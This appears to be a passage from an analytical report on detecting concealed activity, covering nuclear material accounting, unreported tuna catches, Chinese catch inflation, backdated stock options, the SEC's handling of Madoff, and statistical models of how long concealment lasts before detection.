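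Some activities may leave almost no distinctive trace at any distance. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, point out that enriching uranium or separating plutonium produces emissions or requires large buildings, whereas final assembly of a weapon can take place in small laboratories. Nuclear verification therefore concentrates on the material. A verifier has to identify the stage of an activity that cannot be made small, and will have little warning if the concealer completes that stage elsewhere or buys its product.

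Even a strong trace may not identify who made it. The Volkswagen researchers had the culprit's car, and inspectors at Yongbyon knew who ran the plant. But with data from the CFC-11 stations, researchers could trace the emissions to two provinces, not to a particular factory. The gas may also be emitted far from where it was made, since one company can make it and sell it to foam manufacturers hundreds of kilometres away. Investigators had to visit those manufacturers and ask what they were using.

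## Reported numbers that do not add up

Concealed activities also leave traces in other people's records. A fleet that under-reports its catch still has to sell the fish to buyers who may record the purchase, and Iran's unreported 1991 uranium import was discovered because the supplier also had a record of it. An analyst can use such records to predict what an honest declaration would contain, then check whether the actual declaration differs by more than honest error could explain.

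The method needs a record that the concealer does not control and a reliable way to get from that record to the declared quantity. Most disputes are about the second requirement. For example, auction houses count fish sold, which can differ from the number caught for many innocent reasons.

### Balancing the books on nuclear material

The operator of a nuclear plant measures its stock at the start and end of each period and records everything that enters or leaves. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Material Unaccounted for* gives the standard equation:

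MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

MUF is the material unaccounted for. PB is the opening stock, X the receipts, Y the shipments and PE the closing stock that staff measure. The expression in brackets is the book stock, which is what the plant should still hold. The American nuclear regulator, the NRC, calls MUF the inventory difference.

If all the material is in countable items, material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero, and any other result means something has gone wrong, if only in the bookkeeping. The same logic applies when investigators compare chips sold with chips located, because chips are countable too. But staff have to weigh and sample powders and liquids, and every measurement has an error, so MUF for these materials is almost never exactly zero.

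Suppose a plant opens the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 500, ships 490 and measures 107 at the end. Its book stock is 110 kilograms, so 3 kilograms are unaccounted for. Suppose also that the standard error, the typical size of an honest mistake, is 0.5 kilograms for each stock measurement and 1.5 kilograms each for the year's receipts and shipments. If the errors are independent, they combine to

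√(0.5² + 1.5² + 1.5² + 0.5²) = √5 ≈ 2.2 kilograms

The inspector must then choose an acceptable probability of a false alarm. The IAEA usually sets it at 5% or less, to limit the number of discrepancies it must investigate. At 5%, the alarm threshold is 1.645 standard errors, or 3.7 kilograms. The missing 3 kilograms would not raise an alarm, but 5 kilograms would.

The threshold also determines how much plutonium someone could remove without much risk.

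| Amount removed in the year | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| 2 kg | 23% |
| 3.7 kg | 50% |
| 5 kg | 72% |
| 7.4 kg | 95% |

A thief could take 2 kilograms a year and have 8 after four years, enough for a bomb. A test on the four-year total would detect this about 59% of the time if the measurement errors vary from year to year. The chance is lower if a badly calibrated instrument errs in the same direction every year. Measurement errors also tend to grow in proportion to the material handled, so a plant ten times larger with equally good instruments would have a threshold of 37 kilograms.

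The calculation also depends on honest inputs. An operator who falsifies the closing stock to match the books gets a MUF of zero, so inspectors have to take their own measurements, as they did with the waste cylinders in South Africa. The balance also cannot show whether the books are complete, since Iran's could have balanced without the uranium it imported in 1991.

### Tuna sold and tuna caught

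Most of the southern bluefin tuna catch is eaten in Japan as sashimi. Australia, Japan and New Zealand agreed catch limits in the 1980s, and the limits began to constrain Japan's longline fleet in 1989. In 1993 the three countries set up the Commission for the Conservation of Southern Bluefin Tuna (CCSBT), which relied mainly on logbooks filled in by the crews to track what the fleet caught.

Scientists raised the possibility of unreported catches almost immediately. In December 1996 a surveillance flight found at least 50 longline vessels, 40 of them Japanese, in a fishing ground that Japan had officially closed. Polacheck and Davies (2008), in *Considerations of the Implications of Large Unreported Catches of Southern Bluefin Tuna*, recount that Japan then tightened some of its rules but the commission took no substantial steps to verify catches. Around the end of the 1990s the commission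 received an analysis of Japanese market data, but it was soon withdrawn because of doubts about the data. In 2005 Australia presented new analyses and agreed with Japan to commission an independent review.

The review panel, which reported in 2006, compared the tuna sold at Japan's wholesale auctions with the catches fleets had reported, allowing for several complications.

| Complication | Error if the panel ignored it |
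|---|---|
| Supermarket chains buy some tuna directly, outside the auctions | Estimated catch too low |
| Some fish pass through more than one auction | Estimated catch too high |
| The auctions also sell tuna from Korean and Taiwanese vessels | Japanese catch too high |
| The auctions also sell tuna from Australian farms | Longline catch too high |
| Traders can keep frozen tuna for several years | Catch assigned to the wrong year |

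The panel's members could not agree on all the corrections, so they gave two sets of estimates, both of which showed a very large gap. About 178,000 tonnes of longline-caught tuna went unreported between 1985 and 2005. From 1994 to 2005, catches exceeded the agreed national quotas by about 133,000 tonnes, or 11,000 a year, while Japan's own annual quota was about 6,000.

The timing supports the finding, because the gap appeared when crews had a motive to hide fish. In 1984–1988, before the quotas constrained the fleet, the estimated gap was between −3% and 7%. From 1990 the unreported catch was larger than Japan's entire reported catch, and in some years more than twice as large. However, this pattern depends on the assumed share of tuna sold directly to supermarkets, for which there were few data. If that share was larger than assumed, there were substantial unreported catches in most of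 the 1980s too.

The commission kept the review confidential while its members argued in public. The New Zealand Herald quoted New Zealand's fisheries minister: "They are selling fish they have theoretically not caught". UPI's *Japan allegedly stole huge amount of tuna* (2006) reports that the head of Australia's fisheries authority claimed Japan and its suppliers had caught up to three times the Japanese quota in each of the previous 20 years. His claim goes beyond the panel's estimates, which show little or no excess in the 1980s. Japan admitted far less, acknowledging in its paper for the commission, the CCSBT's *Review of Japanese SBT Fisheries in the 2006 Fishing Season* (2006), that it exceeded its 6,065-tonne quota by 1,790 tonnes in 2005. Japan also accused Australia of exceeding its limit, according to The Japan Times Weekly's *Tuna conservation commission meets*, and the commission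 reviewed Australia's tuna farms at the same time.

Japanese vessels probably caught much of the excess. The commission cut Japan's quota by about half, and Japan's fishing industry later acknowledged unreported catches. But investigators could not tell from sales figures which vessels had caught the fish, or where. Observers on Japanese vessels recorded catch rates no higher than those in the logbooks. Crews would have needed rates two or three times as high to catch the missing tuna during their reported fishing. Polacheck and Davies suggest that vessels may have fished outside the official season, which covered at most 36% of the days on which they could have fished. They also suggest that crews may have logged the tuna as bigeye, since the two are hard to tell apart once gutted and frozen.

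If the concealment began in 1990 and the Australian papers of 2005 count as exposure, detection took about 15 years. The auctions had been producing sales data all that time, but agreement on how to interpret them was slow because the subject was sensitive and the commission's scientists could not reach consensus. Japan has since given each vessel its own quota and introduced tags for individual fish, and the CCSBT has used Japanese market data to check catches for over 15 years.

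### A catch that was too large

Fishing quotas give fleets a reason to report too little, but officials with production targets have a reason to report too much. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) compiles the only global fisheries statistics and generally has to accept the figures its member countries supply. Watson and Pauly (2001) argued in *Systematic distortions in world fisheries catch trends* that China's figures were far too high.

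The two researchers had no second record of the Chinese catch, so they calculated what it should have been. Watson and his colleagues had already mapped the world's reported catches in half-degree cells, and the two researchers used features such as water depth and coral reefs to predict the catch in each region. According to Newsweek (2002), the predictions were accurate in most places but far below the reported catch in China. Down To Earth's *Fishy depictions* reports that Chinese waters cover 1% of the world's sea surface but accounted for 40% of the difference between reported and corrected catches.

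A prediction is weaker evidence than an auction record. If Chinese waters were unusually rich for a reason the model omitted, an honest figure would have looked false. Pang, Pauly and Watson, in *The Marine Fisheries of China*, therefore assembled other evidence, including over-reporting in other branches of Chinese food production and studies of how much fish the fleets caught for a given effort. Perhaps the best support for the claim is that China's central government also distrusted the figures. It had announced a policy of zero growth in catches, partly to stop local officials from exaggerating.

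Checking with the officials who had reported the figures was no help. A man quoted in Newsweek said he called local and provincial agencies to ask whether their numbers were real. The agencies always said yes, he said, "But we have no proof."

The false figures also distorted the world total. Official statistics showed the global catch gradually rising, but the corrected figures showed it had been falling since 1988, according to The Irish Times' *Something fishy about the figures*. The head of the FAO's fisheries data unit replied that the "alleged discrepancies" mattered mainly for China's coastal fisheries. He was in China helping to improve the statistics when Science News reached him for comment for *Fishy data hid decline in global catch*. As with the Soviet whaling returns, the errors were clear in the detailed figures but not in the total.

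### Stock options with lucky dates

Numbers can also be suspiciously good, like the steady returns that the fraudster Bernard Madoff reported to his investors. In the 1990s many American executives received stock options dated on days when their company's share price was unusually low. An option gives its holder the right to buy the company's shares later at a fixed price, usually the market price on the day of the grant, so a lower price that day means a larger profit. If the price is $20 instead of $30, a holder of 100,000 options can eventually gain an extra $1 million.

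Backdating a stock option means choosing a past day when the share price was low and recording it as the day of the grant. This gave executives an immediate paper gain that the company did not report as pay. Under the accounting rules of the time, companies had to record an expense for options priced below the market price on the grant date, but not for options priced at it. Until August 2002, companies could report grants to executives weeks or even more than a year later, which gave them time to look back for a day with a low share price.

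In 1997, David Yermack of New York University noticed that share prices tended to rise after executives received stock option grants. He took this as a sign that executives arranged to receive options just before good news. *On the timing of CEO stock option awards* (Lie 2004, published in *Management Science* in 2005) examined 5,977 grants to chief executives between 1992 and 2002. For grants that did not follow a yearly schedule, share prices fell by about 3% relative to expectations in the 30 trading days before the grant and rose by almost 4% in the 30 days after it. The pattern was much weaker for scheduled grants.

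Executives who knew their company's plans could have produced such a pattern without falsifying any dates. To test this, Lie split each share's return into a part specific to the firm and a part that a standard model predicted from movements across the whole stock market. He then compared each grant date with five random dates on which the same firm had made no grant. Unscheduled grants were significantly more likely to fall just after the market-driven part had been low and just before it was high. Chief executives can hardly know what the whole market will do in the next two days, even if they may know next month's earnings, so Lie concluded that someone must have set at least some of the dates afterwards.

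He acknowledged that executives might have some ability to forecast the market. A change in the law provided a better test. From 29 August 2002, executives had to report grants within two business days, which left them little time to pick an earlier date. Heron and Lie, in *Does backdating explain the stock price pattern around executive stock option grants*, found that the price movements in the weeks before and after a grant had been five to six times larger before the rule than after it. Under the new rule, the movements disappeared completely for grants reported within a day but persisted for those reported late, a difference that forecasting skill would not explain.

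Heron and Lie (2009), in *What Fraction of Stock Option Grants to Top Executives Have Been Backdated*, then estimated how common the practice was. Without manipulation, a share should do worse after the grant than before it about half the time. Suppose a fraction *p* of grants have manipulated dates, and that for these the share always does better afterwards. The fraction *q* of grants followed by worse returns is then

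q = 0.5 × (1 − p), so p = 1 − 2q

In 39,888 grants, *q* was about 43%, which gives a *p* of about 14%. An estimated 29% of the 7,774 firms manipulated at least one grant to a top executive between 1996 and 2005. The formula also counts other kinds of manipulation, but *p* was only 0.3% for grants reported within a day, which leave little room for backdating, so backdating probably explains nearly all of the 14%.

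### From a pattern to named companies

Lie's method could show that backdating was common, but he warned that it might be useless for identifying the firms involved. *The Perfect Payday* (Forelle and Bandler, 2006), a *Wall Street Journal* article, named companies. The reporters asked Lie for a list of firms whose shares had risen sharply after grants. For each firm, they ranked the roughly 252 trading days in a year by how much the share price rose over the next 20 trading days. A grant dated at random has a 1 in 252 chance of falling on the best day. At Affiliated Computer Services, the six grants to Jeffrey Rich fell on days ranked first, first, second, second, third and fourth in their years. The reporters put the odds of such a favourable pattern occurring by chance at about one in 300 billion.

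These odds need some correction because the reporters looked for extreme cases, and the luckiest of 7,800 firms would look remarkable even if nobody cheated. Multiplying by 7,800 turns one in 300 billion into about one in 38 million, which is still negligible. But the odds for another company, Brooks Automation, go from one in nine million to about one in 1,150. There could also be innocent explanations other than chance. A spokeswoman for Affiliated Computer Services said that the company granted options when the share price dipped. That could explain why the price fell before the grants, but not why it rose so reliably afterwards.

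Rich called the dates "blind luck". In 2010 his former company settled charges that it had backdated grants from 1995 to 2006 and falsely denied doing so (SEC, *Affiliated Computer Services, Inc. Settles Charges of Stock Options Backdating*, 2010). Comverse Technology told the reporters that all its grants were lawful, then announced a board review a week later. By September 2006 the SEC was investigating more than 100 companies, its chairman told the Senate (Cox, *Testimony Concerning Options Backdating*, 2006). By March 2007, 257 companies had announced internal reviews or were under federal investigation.

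| Company | Years of backdating, as alleged or found | First public report or inquiry | Detection lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comverse Technology | 1991–2002 | March 2006 | 14 to 15 years |
| Affiliated Computer Services | 1995–2006 | March 2006 | About 11 years |
| Mercury Interactive | 1996–2002 | November 2004 | Almost 9 years |

Two of the three companies had stopped backdating in 2002, well before anyone exposed them. Heron and Lie estimate that among unscheduled grants at the market price, the kind most tempting to backdate, the manipulated share fell from 23% to 10% after the two-day reporting rule. Faster reporting thus ended much of the backdating before investigators found it.

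It is less clear who uncovered the practice. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Probe Into Stock Options May Widen* credits the researchers with setting off the investigations. But the SEC had charged the software company Peregrine Systems over similar practices in 2003, as part of a larger fraud case, and *Forbes* reported that a 2004 tip had alerted the agency. Outside researchers seem to have been the first to show how widespread the practice was. For Mercury Interactive, a careful coder would record the person or group who noticed as "unknown".

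Auditors had access to company files throughout, yet each of the five largest audit firms had clients that manipulated grants. That access may have been part of the problem, because if someone had falsified the board's minutes, an auditor who checked a grant against them would find matching dates. A single grant at a low price also looks like luck. The pattern appears only when someone compares many grants with share prices, which executives could not alter retrospectively. Academics, who did not depend on the companies for fees, could make this comparison because companies had been required since 1992 to publish details of top executives' grants.

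But public data could not show when a board had actually decided, who had chosen the date or whether the directors knew. Vitesse Semiconductor told Forelle and Bandler that its minutes confirmed the dates of its grants, but refused to give them a copy. Investigators with legal powers could demand such records. The SEC alleged that executives at Brocade Communications had falsified minutes and job offers, so that some employees appeared to have received options before the company had hired them.

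### False alarms

A suspicious pattern can have an honest explanation. The Wall Street Journal (2006) examined well-timed grants to Eugene Isenberg, the chief executive of the drilling company Nabors. The company showed the newspaper internal documents, some of which supported its claim that the dates were correct. Nobody outside the company could have ruled out backdating.

The share of alarms that are false depends on how rare cheating is. Suppose a regulator tests 1,000 firms, of which 20 cheat, and the test flags 80% of cheating firms and 5% of honest ones. It flags 16 cheating firms and 49 honest ones, so only about 25% of the 65 flagged firms have cheated. Even if the test caught all 20 cheating firms, only about 29% of the flagged firms would have cheated.

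The regulator can demand stronger evidence before it flags a firm, or run a second test on the firms that fail the first. The table assumes that results follow a bell curve and that the second test is as good as the first and independent of it.

| Procedure | Cheats flagged | Honest firms flagged | Share of flagged firms that cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test, 5% false positives | 16 | 49 | 25% |
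| One test, 0.1% false positives | 5 | 1 | 85% |
| Two tests in a row, each with 5% false positives | 13 | 2 | 84% |

The stricter threshold misses three quarters of the cheats, while the second test misses only three more than the first. But the second test works only if the two tests do not share a source of error. If two studies of the tuna market both misjudged direct sales to supermarkets, their agreement would be little evidence that they were right.

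Backdating was easier to pursue because it was so common. If 29% of 1,000 firms cheat, the original test flags 232 cheating firms and about 36 honest ones, so 87% of its alarms are correct. A regulator looking for something much rarer should expect most alarms from such a test to be false, and should treat each one as grounds for requesting documents, not for an accusation. If the test is repeated every year and the results are independent, an honest firm has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm in ten years.

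## How long concealment lasted in the known cases

In the cases with usable dates, detection took between two months and 45 years. The table below also includes the fraud of Bernard Madoff, a New York broker whose investment business reported fictitious profits until December 2008. A dash marks a date that is missing or too uncertain to enter.

| Domain | Case | Who revealed it | Start | First sign | Exposure | Confirmation | Detection lag |
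|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms control | North Korea's plutonium declaration | Inspectors | May 1992 | July 1992 | July 1992 | April 1993 | 2 months |
| Arms control | Iraq's biological weapons | Inspectors | April 1991 | – | February 1995 | July–August 1995 | Almost 4 years |
| Arms control | Syria's reactor | Intelligence service | About 2001 | Before September 2007 | April 2008 | May 2011 | About 7 years |
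| Arms control | Iraq's calutrons | Several at once | 1982 | – | Mid-1991 | July 1991 | About 9 years |
| Arms control | Iran's uranium import | Inspectors | 1991 | – | 2003 | June 2003 | 11 to 12 years |
| Arms control | Soviet biological weapons | Defector | March 1975 | October 1979 | October 1989 | April 1992 | About 14.5 years |
| Environment | CFC-11 | Outside researchers | About 2013 | – | 2018 | Partial | About 5 years |
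| Environment | Volkswagen | Outside researchers | 2008 | Spring 2013 | May 2014 | September 2015 | 5 to 6 years |
| Environment | *Caribbean Princess* | Insider | 2005 | August 2013 | August 2013 | December 2016 | About 8 years |
| Fisheries | Southern bluefin tuna | Regulator (a member state) | 1990 | December 1996 | 2005 | 2006 | About 15 years |
| Fisheries | Soviet whaling | Successor government | 1948 | Early 1960s | November 1993 | 1995 | 45 years |
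| Finance | Mercury Interactive | Unknown | 1996 | – | November 2004 | – | Almost 9 years |
| Finance | Affiliated Computer Services | Outside researchers | 1995 | – | March 2006 | 2010 | About 11 years |
| Finance | Madoff | Outside analyst | About 1988 | June 1992 | May 2000 | December 2008 | About 12 years |
| Finance | Comverse Technology | Outside researchers | 1991 | – | March 2006 | – | 14 to 15 years |

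Natanz and South Africa's bombs are left out because neither government had broken a duty to declare them. China's inflated catch figures are also left out, since the exaggeration has no clear starting date.

The median of the 15 lags is about 9 years. The groups within the table are very small.

| Group | Cases | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arms control | 6 | 2 months to 14.5 years | About 8 years |
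| Environment | 3 | 5 to 8 years | 5 to 6 years |
| Fisheries | 2 | 15 and 45 years | Too few |
| Finance | 4 | 9 to 15 years | 11 to 12 years |
| Revealed by outside researchers or analysts | 5 | 5 to 15 years | About 11 years |
| Revealed by inspectors or regulators | 4 | 2 months to 15 years | About 8 years |

Every other channel accounts for only one case. Concealment lasted 7 years before an intelligence service uncovered it, 8 before an insider in a firm did, 14.5 before a defector did and 45 before a successor government did.

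These medians are not reliable enough to rank the channels. One more quick detection by inspectors would cut their median from 8 years to 4, and the researchers' cases are not fully independent, since the same newspaper article exposed both Comverse and Affiliated Computer Services. The inspectors' four lags still suggest that access matters more than the channel itself. Inspectors needed two months in North Korea and under four years in Iraq, where they could enter buildings and demand explanations. The two long lags, for Iran's import and the tuna, ended when somebody used a trade record that had existed for years.

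### Noticing and accepting

Authorities and experts often doubt the first evidence, which causes a further delay that the detection lag does not show. Seven cases have dates good enough to separate the time until someone outside noticed from the time until an official finding or an admission.

| Case | Start to first sign | First sign to confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea's plutonium declaration | 2 months | 9 months |
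| Soviet biological weapons | 4.5 years | 12.5 years |
| Soviet whaling | 12 to 15 years | 30 to 35 years |
| Southern bluefin tuna | About 7 years | About 10 years |
| Madoff | About 4 years | 16.5 years |
| Volkswagen | About 5 years | About 2.5 years |
| *Caribbean Princess* | About 8 years | A little over 3 years |

In five of the seven cases, people took longer to accept the evidence of concealment than to notice it. The exceptions were Volkswagen and the *Caribbean Princess*, where the authorities could examine the car or ship itself and make delay expensive for the company. Where the evidence was circumstantial, as with the anthrax at Sverdlovsk or the empty whaling grounds, doubters had an innocent explanation and nobody could force a resolution.

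Hindsight probably exaggerates the pattern. After a scandal, investigators search the files for early warnings and usually find some, but nobody does this for the many warnings that came to nothing. The evidence against Madoff in 1992, for example, was weak. Dating the first sign to 2000, when somebody accused him directly, changes the two intervals to about 12 and 8.5 years.

### Madoff and the Securities and Exchange Commission

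Madoff ran a Ponzi scheme, paying existing investors with money from new ones. It reportedly lasted about 20 years, according to ABA Journal's *SEC Never Did 'Thorough & Competent' Madoff Probe, Internal Report Says*. For perhaps 13 of those years, his firm made none of the trades it claimed to have made.

Harry Markopolos discovered the fraud while trying to copy Madoff's strategy. In late 1999, his employer, the Boston investment firm Rampart, asked him to design a competing product. According to *Testimony of Harry Markopolos* (2009), he suspected fraud within five minutes of reading a one-page marketing document.

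Madoff claimed to own 30 to 35 large stocks that tracked the S&P 100, an index of big American companies, and to trade options on the index. Selling call options would earn him a fee but cap his gains, and buying put options would limit his losses. A fund run this way should move with the market, but by less. Markopolos compared the claims with public data.

| What he checked | What he expected | What he found |
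|---|---|---|
| Losing months, January 1993 to March 2000 | Many more than three, since the S&P 500 had 28 in 87 | 3 in 87 |
| Correlation with the S&P 500 | 30% to 60% | 6% |
| Options on the S&P 100 | Enough contracts to carry out the strategy | Too few in existence |

Luck could have explained so few losing months. If the options had halved the market's rate of losing months, and months were independent, about one fund in 5,000 would have three or fewer, so one among several thousand funds might do it by chance. The options were much stronger evidence, because luck could not explain trades in contracts that did not exist. Madoff could have traded privately with banks instead of on an exchange, but employees of another investment firm concluded in internal emails that he could not have found anyone to take the other side of such large trades.

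In 2000 Markopolos could not tell whether Madoff's profits were fictional or came from front-running, the illegal practice of trading just ahead of customers' orders. On a trip to Europe in 2002 he met 14 private banks and funds, and all of them boasted that Madoff would still accept their money although he had closed his fund to others. This helped him decide that the profits were fictional, because a Ponzi scheme needs a constant supply of new money, while extra money would have reduced a front-runner's returns and made him easier to catch.

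Markopolos took his evidence to the SEC repeatedly:

- In May 2000 he gave the Boston office eight pages of analysis. He believed that the enforcement director he met there understood none of it.
- In 2001 he sent an expanded version. He dates it to October, but Kotz (2009), in *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz*, dates it to March.
- In autumn 2005 he submitted a report entitled "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud". It listed about 30 warning signs and called a Ponzi scheme "highly likely". A Boston official spent several hours mastering the argument and passed him on to the New York office, where Madoff was based.
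- In June 2007 he emailed New York the documents of a fund that let clients borrow to invest more with Madoff, which he took as a sign that the scheme was short of cash.
- In spring 2008 he sent the report to the SEC's new head of risk assessment and heard nothing more.

After Madoff confessed, the office of SEC inspector general Kotz investigated the agency's failure to catch him. It found that the SEC had received six substantive complaints between 1992 and 2008, counting the versions of Markopolos's report as one. The SEC conducted two investigations and three examinations in response to such warnings, but it did not confirm Madoff's trades with an independent third party in any of them. The consultants Kotz hired considered that confirmation the most important step in checking for a Ponzi scheme.

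SEC staff came close to uncovering Madoff's fraud several times. In 1992 they wanted records from the Depository Trust Company, which keeps accounts of who holds which securities, but they got them from Madoff instead. In 2004 and 2005 two offices examined him at the same time without knowing it, until Madoff told one of the teams. One team drafted a request for trading data to the National Association of Securities Dealers, an industry regulator, but never sent it because the data would take too long to review. In the other examination, an assistant director contacted a financial institution that Madoff said cleared his trades. The institution replied that his account showed no activity in the period, but the assistant director did not follow up.

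The staff repeated the mistake in the investigation that followed Markopolos's 2005 report. They asked the NASD whether Madoff had held any options on a certain date, learned that he had not, and did not follow up. They also drafted a letter to the European firms he claimed to trade with but decided not to send it. They spent much of their effort on whether he should register as an investment adviser.

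Kotz attributes these failures to inexperienced staff, poor planning and a narrow focus. The examiners in 2004 and 2005 looked mainly for front-running, and accepted Madoff's explanations when he contradicted himself. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Investigation of Failure of the SEC To Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* found no evidence that an improper connection had influenced the work. Many private firms looked at the same signs and decided not to invest, so lack of evidence is not a good excuse for the SEC's failures.

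Madoff told hesitant investors that the SEC had examined him, which reassured some of them. An inspection that checks the wrong thing can therefore make exposure less likely, because other people stop looking.

Madoff's scheme ended when investors tried to withdraw more money than he had during the 2008 financial crisis, and he confessed that December before any regulator had stopped him. Markopolos thinks investors went to Madoff first because his investments looked safe and easy to sell. The Los Angeles Times' *Lawmaker says SEC hindering House's Madoff probe* reports Markopolos's claim that the SEC could have stopped the fraud in 2000 at under $7 billion, compared with potential losses of $50 billion by the end. ABC News' *SEC mishandled Madoff probes, agency watchdog says* reports that a court sentenced Madoff to 150 years in prison in June 2009.

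Markopolos had reason to judge the SEC harshly because it had ignored him, and he had lost his records for 2003 and 2004. But the inspector general confirmed the essentials of his account from the SEC's own files. The SEC received specific, credible evidence in May 2000, so exposure should be dated to that month, which gives a detection lag of about 12 years. Dating exposure to the confession instead would give a lag of about 20 years.

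### From lags to a hazard rate

A median lag says when half of the cases have come to light, but a regulator may want to know how many remain hidden after three years or ten. For this we need the hazard rate, *h*. If it is constant, a secret that has survived for ten years is as likely to fail in the next month as a new one, and the chance that it is still hidden after time *t* is

S(t) = e^(−ht)

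Setting this to one half gives the median lag, which is ln 2 / *h*, or about 0.69/*h*.

The ACFE's 12-month median for frauds against employers therefore corresponds to a rate of 0.69 per year. To start from a yearly chance *p* instead, use *h* = −ln(1 − *p*). A yearly chance of 15% gives a rate of 0.163 and a median of about 4.3 years. (Dividing 0.69 by 0.15 gives 4.6, which is slightly too long, because 15% is the chance over a whole year and *h* is the rate at each moment.)

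| Time since start | Still hidden, 12-month median | Still hidden, 15% yearly chance | Still hidden, 9-year median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 50% | 85% | 93% |
| 3 years | 13% | 61% | 79% |
| 5 years | 3% | 44% | 68% |
| 10 years | 0.1% | 20% | 46% |

The 15% comes from research on cartels, groups of firms that secretly agree on prices or divide up markets. Cartels hide a forbidden agreement rather than a false declaration, but economists have measured how long they last better than they have for most other kinds of concealment. In 1991, Bryant and Eckard used 184 American convictions to estimate that a cartel had a 13 to 17% chance of being detected each year. In *Cartels*, Combe, Monnier and Legal applied the method to Europe and got about 13%. They describe the American figure as an upper limit that applies only to cartels the authorities eventually detect.

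Harrington and Wei, in *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us About the Duration* *of All Cartels?*, argue that many economists have misread this number. A cartel can end because an authority discovers it or because its members fall out. If the yearly chance of collapse is *c* and the chance of discovery is *d*, the cartel survives the year with probability

(1 − c)(1 − d)

Data on how long cartels lasted show only the chance of avoiding collapse multiplied by the chance of avoiding discovery. A survival rate of 85% could mean no collapses and a 15% chance of discovery, or a 10% chance of collapse and a 5.6% chance of discovery. The 15% is the chance that a cartel ends for any reason, so it is only an upper limit on the chance of discovery. Harrington admits to having confused the two himself. He and Wei put the yearly chance of ending at 17%.

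The 15% figure probably overstates the chance of detecting a firm that acts alone. A single firm with a false declaration has no partners to quarrel with, so it may not face the risk of collapse that ends many cartels. If its only risk were a 5.6% yearly chance of discovery, the median lag would be about 12 years instead of 4.3.

### Does the risk stay constant?

The risk of detection may rise over time, as staff turn over and false records accumulate. It could also fall, because the risk may be highest in the early months, before the participants have a cover story and a routine, and because an inspection that finds nothing can make another less likely.

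In *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, Levenstein and Suslow (2010) studied 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990. The cartels lasted 8.1 years on average. If cartels had ended at a constant rate, that average would determine the whole distribution of durations, so the data can be used to test whether the rate was constant.

| | Constant rate, average of 8.1 years | Actual cartels |
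|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 8.1 years | 5.8 years |
| Median | 5.6 years | 7 years |
| Ended within two years | 22% | Just under 10% |
| Of those that passed five years, share that passed ten | 54% | One third |

On every line, the actual cartels differ from the constant rate as they would if their chance of ending rose with age. That chance works out at about 5% a year in the first two years and 20% a year between the fifth and the tenth.

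However, how the sample was selected could explain much of this result. Levenstein and Suslow point out that very short cartels may form and end unnoticed, so the data understate early endings. The oldest of the 81 cartels began in 1971, but all of them were active after 1990, so the sample also excludes any cartel that started in the 1970s and collapsed after three years.

Enforcement also changed in the 1990s. The United States expanded its amnesty for cartel members who confess in 1993, and the European Commission introduced one in 1996. In 1995, an executive's cooperation with the FBI broke up a cartel in lysine, an animal feed additive. Levenstein and Suslow found that the chance of a cartel ending rose significantly after 1995. Many cartels were already several years old by then, so some of the apparent effect of a cartel's age may be an effect of the date.

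Differences between cases distort the estimate in the opposite direction. Suppose half of all concealers face a 50% chance of exposure each year and half face 5%. The average risk is 27.5% in the first year. By the sixth, nearly all of the high-risk group has been exposed, and the average among those still hidden has fallen to about 7%, though nobody's individual risk has changed. Cartel research faces this problem in practice. *The Determinants of Cartel Duration* reports, in an abstract posted by Sokol, that its results are sensitive to unobserved differences between cartels.

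In the arms control cases, the chance of detection neither rose nor fell steadily. Iraq hid its calutrons from ordinary safeguards inspectors for nine years, but post-war inspectors found them in about two months. Soviet biologists kept their secret through a decade of suspicion, until one of them attended a conference abroad. A more realistic model would keep the detection rate constant until inspectors' access, staff or funding changed, then use a new rate. The simple formula is still useful for a rough estimate over a few years, if conditions stay the same and the user tries several values of *h*.

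### Why famous cases mislead about speed

The 9-year median comes from 15 well-documented scandals, and people document scandals partly because they lasted a long time. If the median fraud lasted 12 months and the rate of detection were constant, 1 fraud in 512 would last at least nine years. Among 10,000 frauds, that is about 20, enough to fill a table like the one above. The famous cases are therefore as compatible with most concealment failing quickly as they are with most of it never being discovered. Addressing the second possibility requires separate estimates of the number of undetected cases.

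More systematic samples of corporate fraud give shorter lags. Dyck and colleagues found a median of 1.2 years for outside detection, far below the 11 to 12 years for finance here, but they capped every case at three years. The samples also differ in kind, since three of the four finance cases in the table involved backdated options, which an investor could not easily notice.

Even a complete list of exposed cases could give the wrong average for how long concealment lasts. Harrington and Wei show that discovered cartels would have the same average duration as all cartels if every cartel faced the same risks of discovery and collapse. If some cartels are easier to discover, they are overrepresented in the sample, and because they are short-lived, the average is too low. The average is too high if some cartels are more likely to collapse, because those tend to end before anyone discovers them.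 In most of their simulations the error was below 20%, though a few overestimates exceeded 30%. But they assumed that authorities date each cartel correctly, which is doubtful because the recorded start date often comes from the earliest surviving document or from a negotiation with the defendants.

An activity may also stop before anyone discovers it, as backdating did at Comverse and Mercury Interactive. *Probability of cartel detection in Spain*, from the Spanish competition authority, therefore measures how long a cartel lasted separately from how long it took to be discovered. Studies that report only duration make detection in such cases look faster than it was.

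The lag before detection can lengthen even when detection is not getting worse. When a regulator becomes more aggressive, the weakest cartels may collapse at once, leaving the older and more stable ones to find. Levenstein and Suslow saw signs of this. Cartels that ended because a member applied for amnesty had lasted 10.3 years on average, compared with 8.2 years for those that ended through other antitrust action, excluding follow-on investigations and customer complaints. In their sample, cartels caught later had also lasted longer than those caught just after 1995.

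Recent cases have the opposite bias, toward short lags. Concealment that began in 2022 can appear in a list drawn up in 2026 only if somebody exposed it within about four years, so a new field will seem to have short lags whatever the true rate of exposure is. An analyst can correct for this by grouping cases by the year concealment began and comparing only the share exposed within the same number of years. But that requires knowing how many cases began each year, including those nobody has found.

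## Estimating how many cases were never found

Suppose 100 firms start hiding something on the same day. Fifty of them will never be caught. The other fifty are discovered at a constant rate with a median lag of 12 months, so 25 are known after one year and 44 after three. An analyst who studies the known cases finds a median lag of a year and concludes that a new scheme has a 50% chance of staying hidden through its first year, when the true chance is 75%.

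If *D* is the detection rate and *F(t)* is the share of all eventual exposures that happen within time *t*, then a new scheme is exposed by time *t* with probability *D* × *F(t)*. The chance that a scheme still hidden at time *t* will ever come to light is

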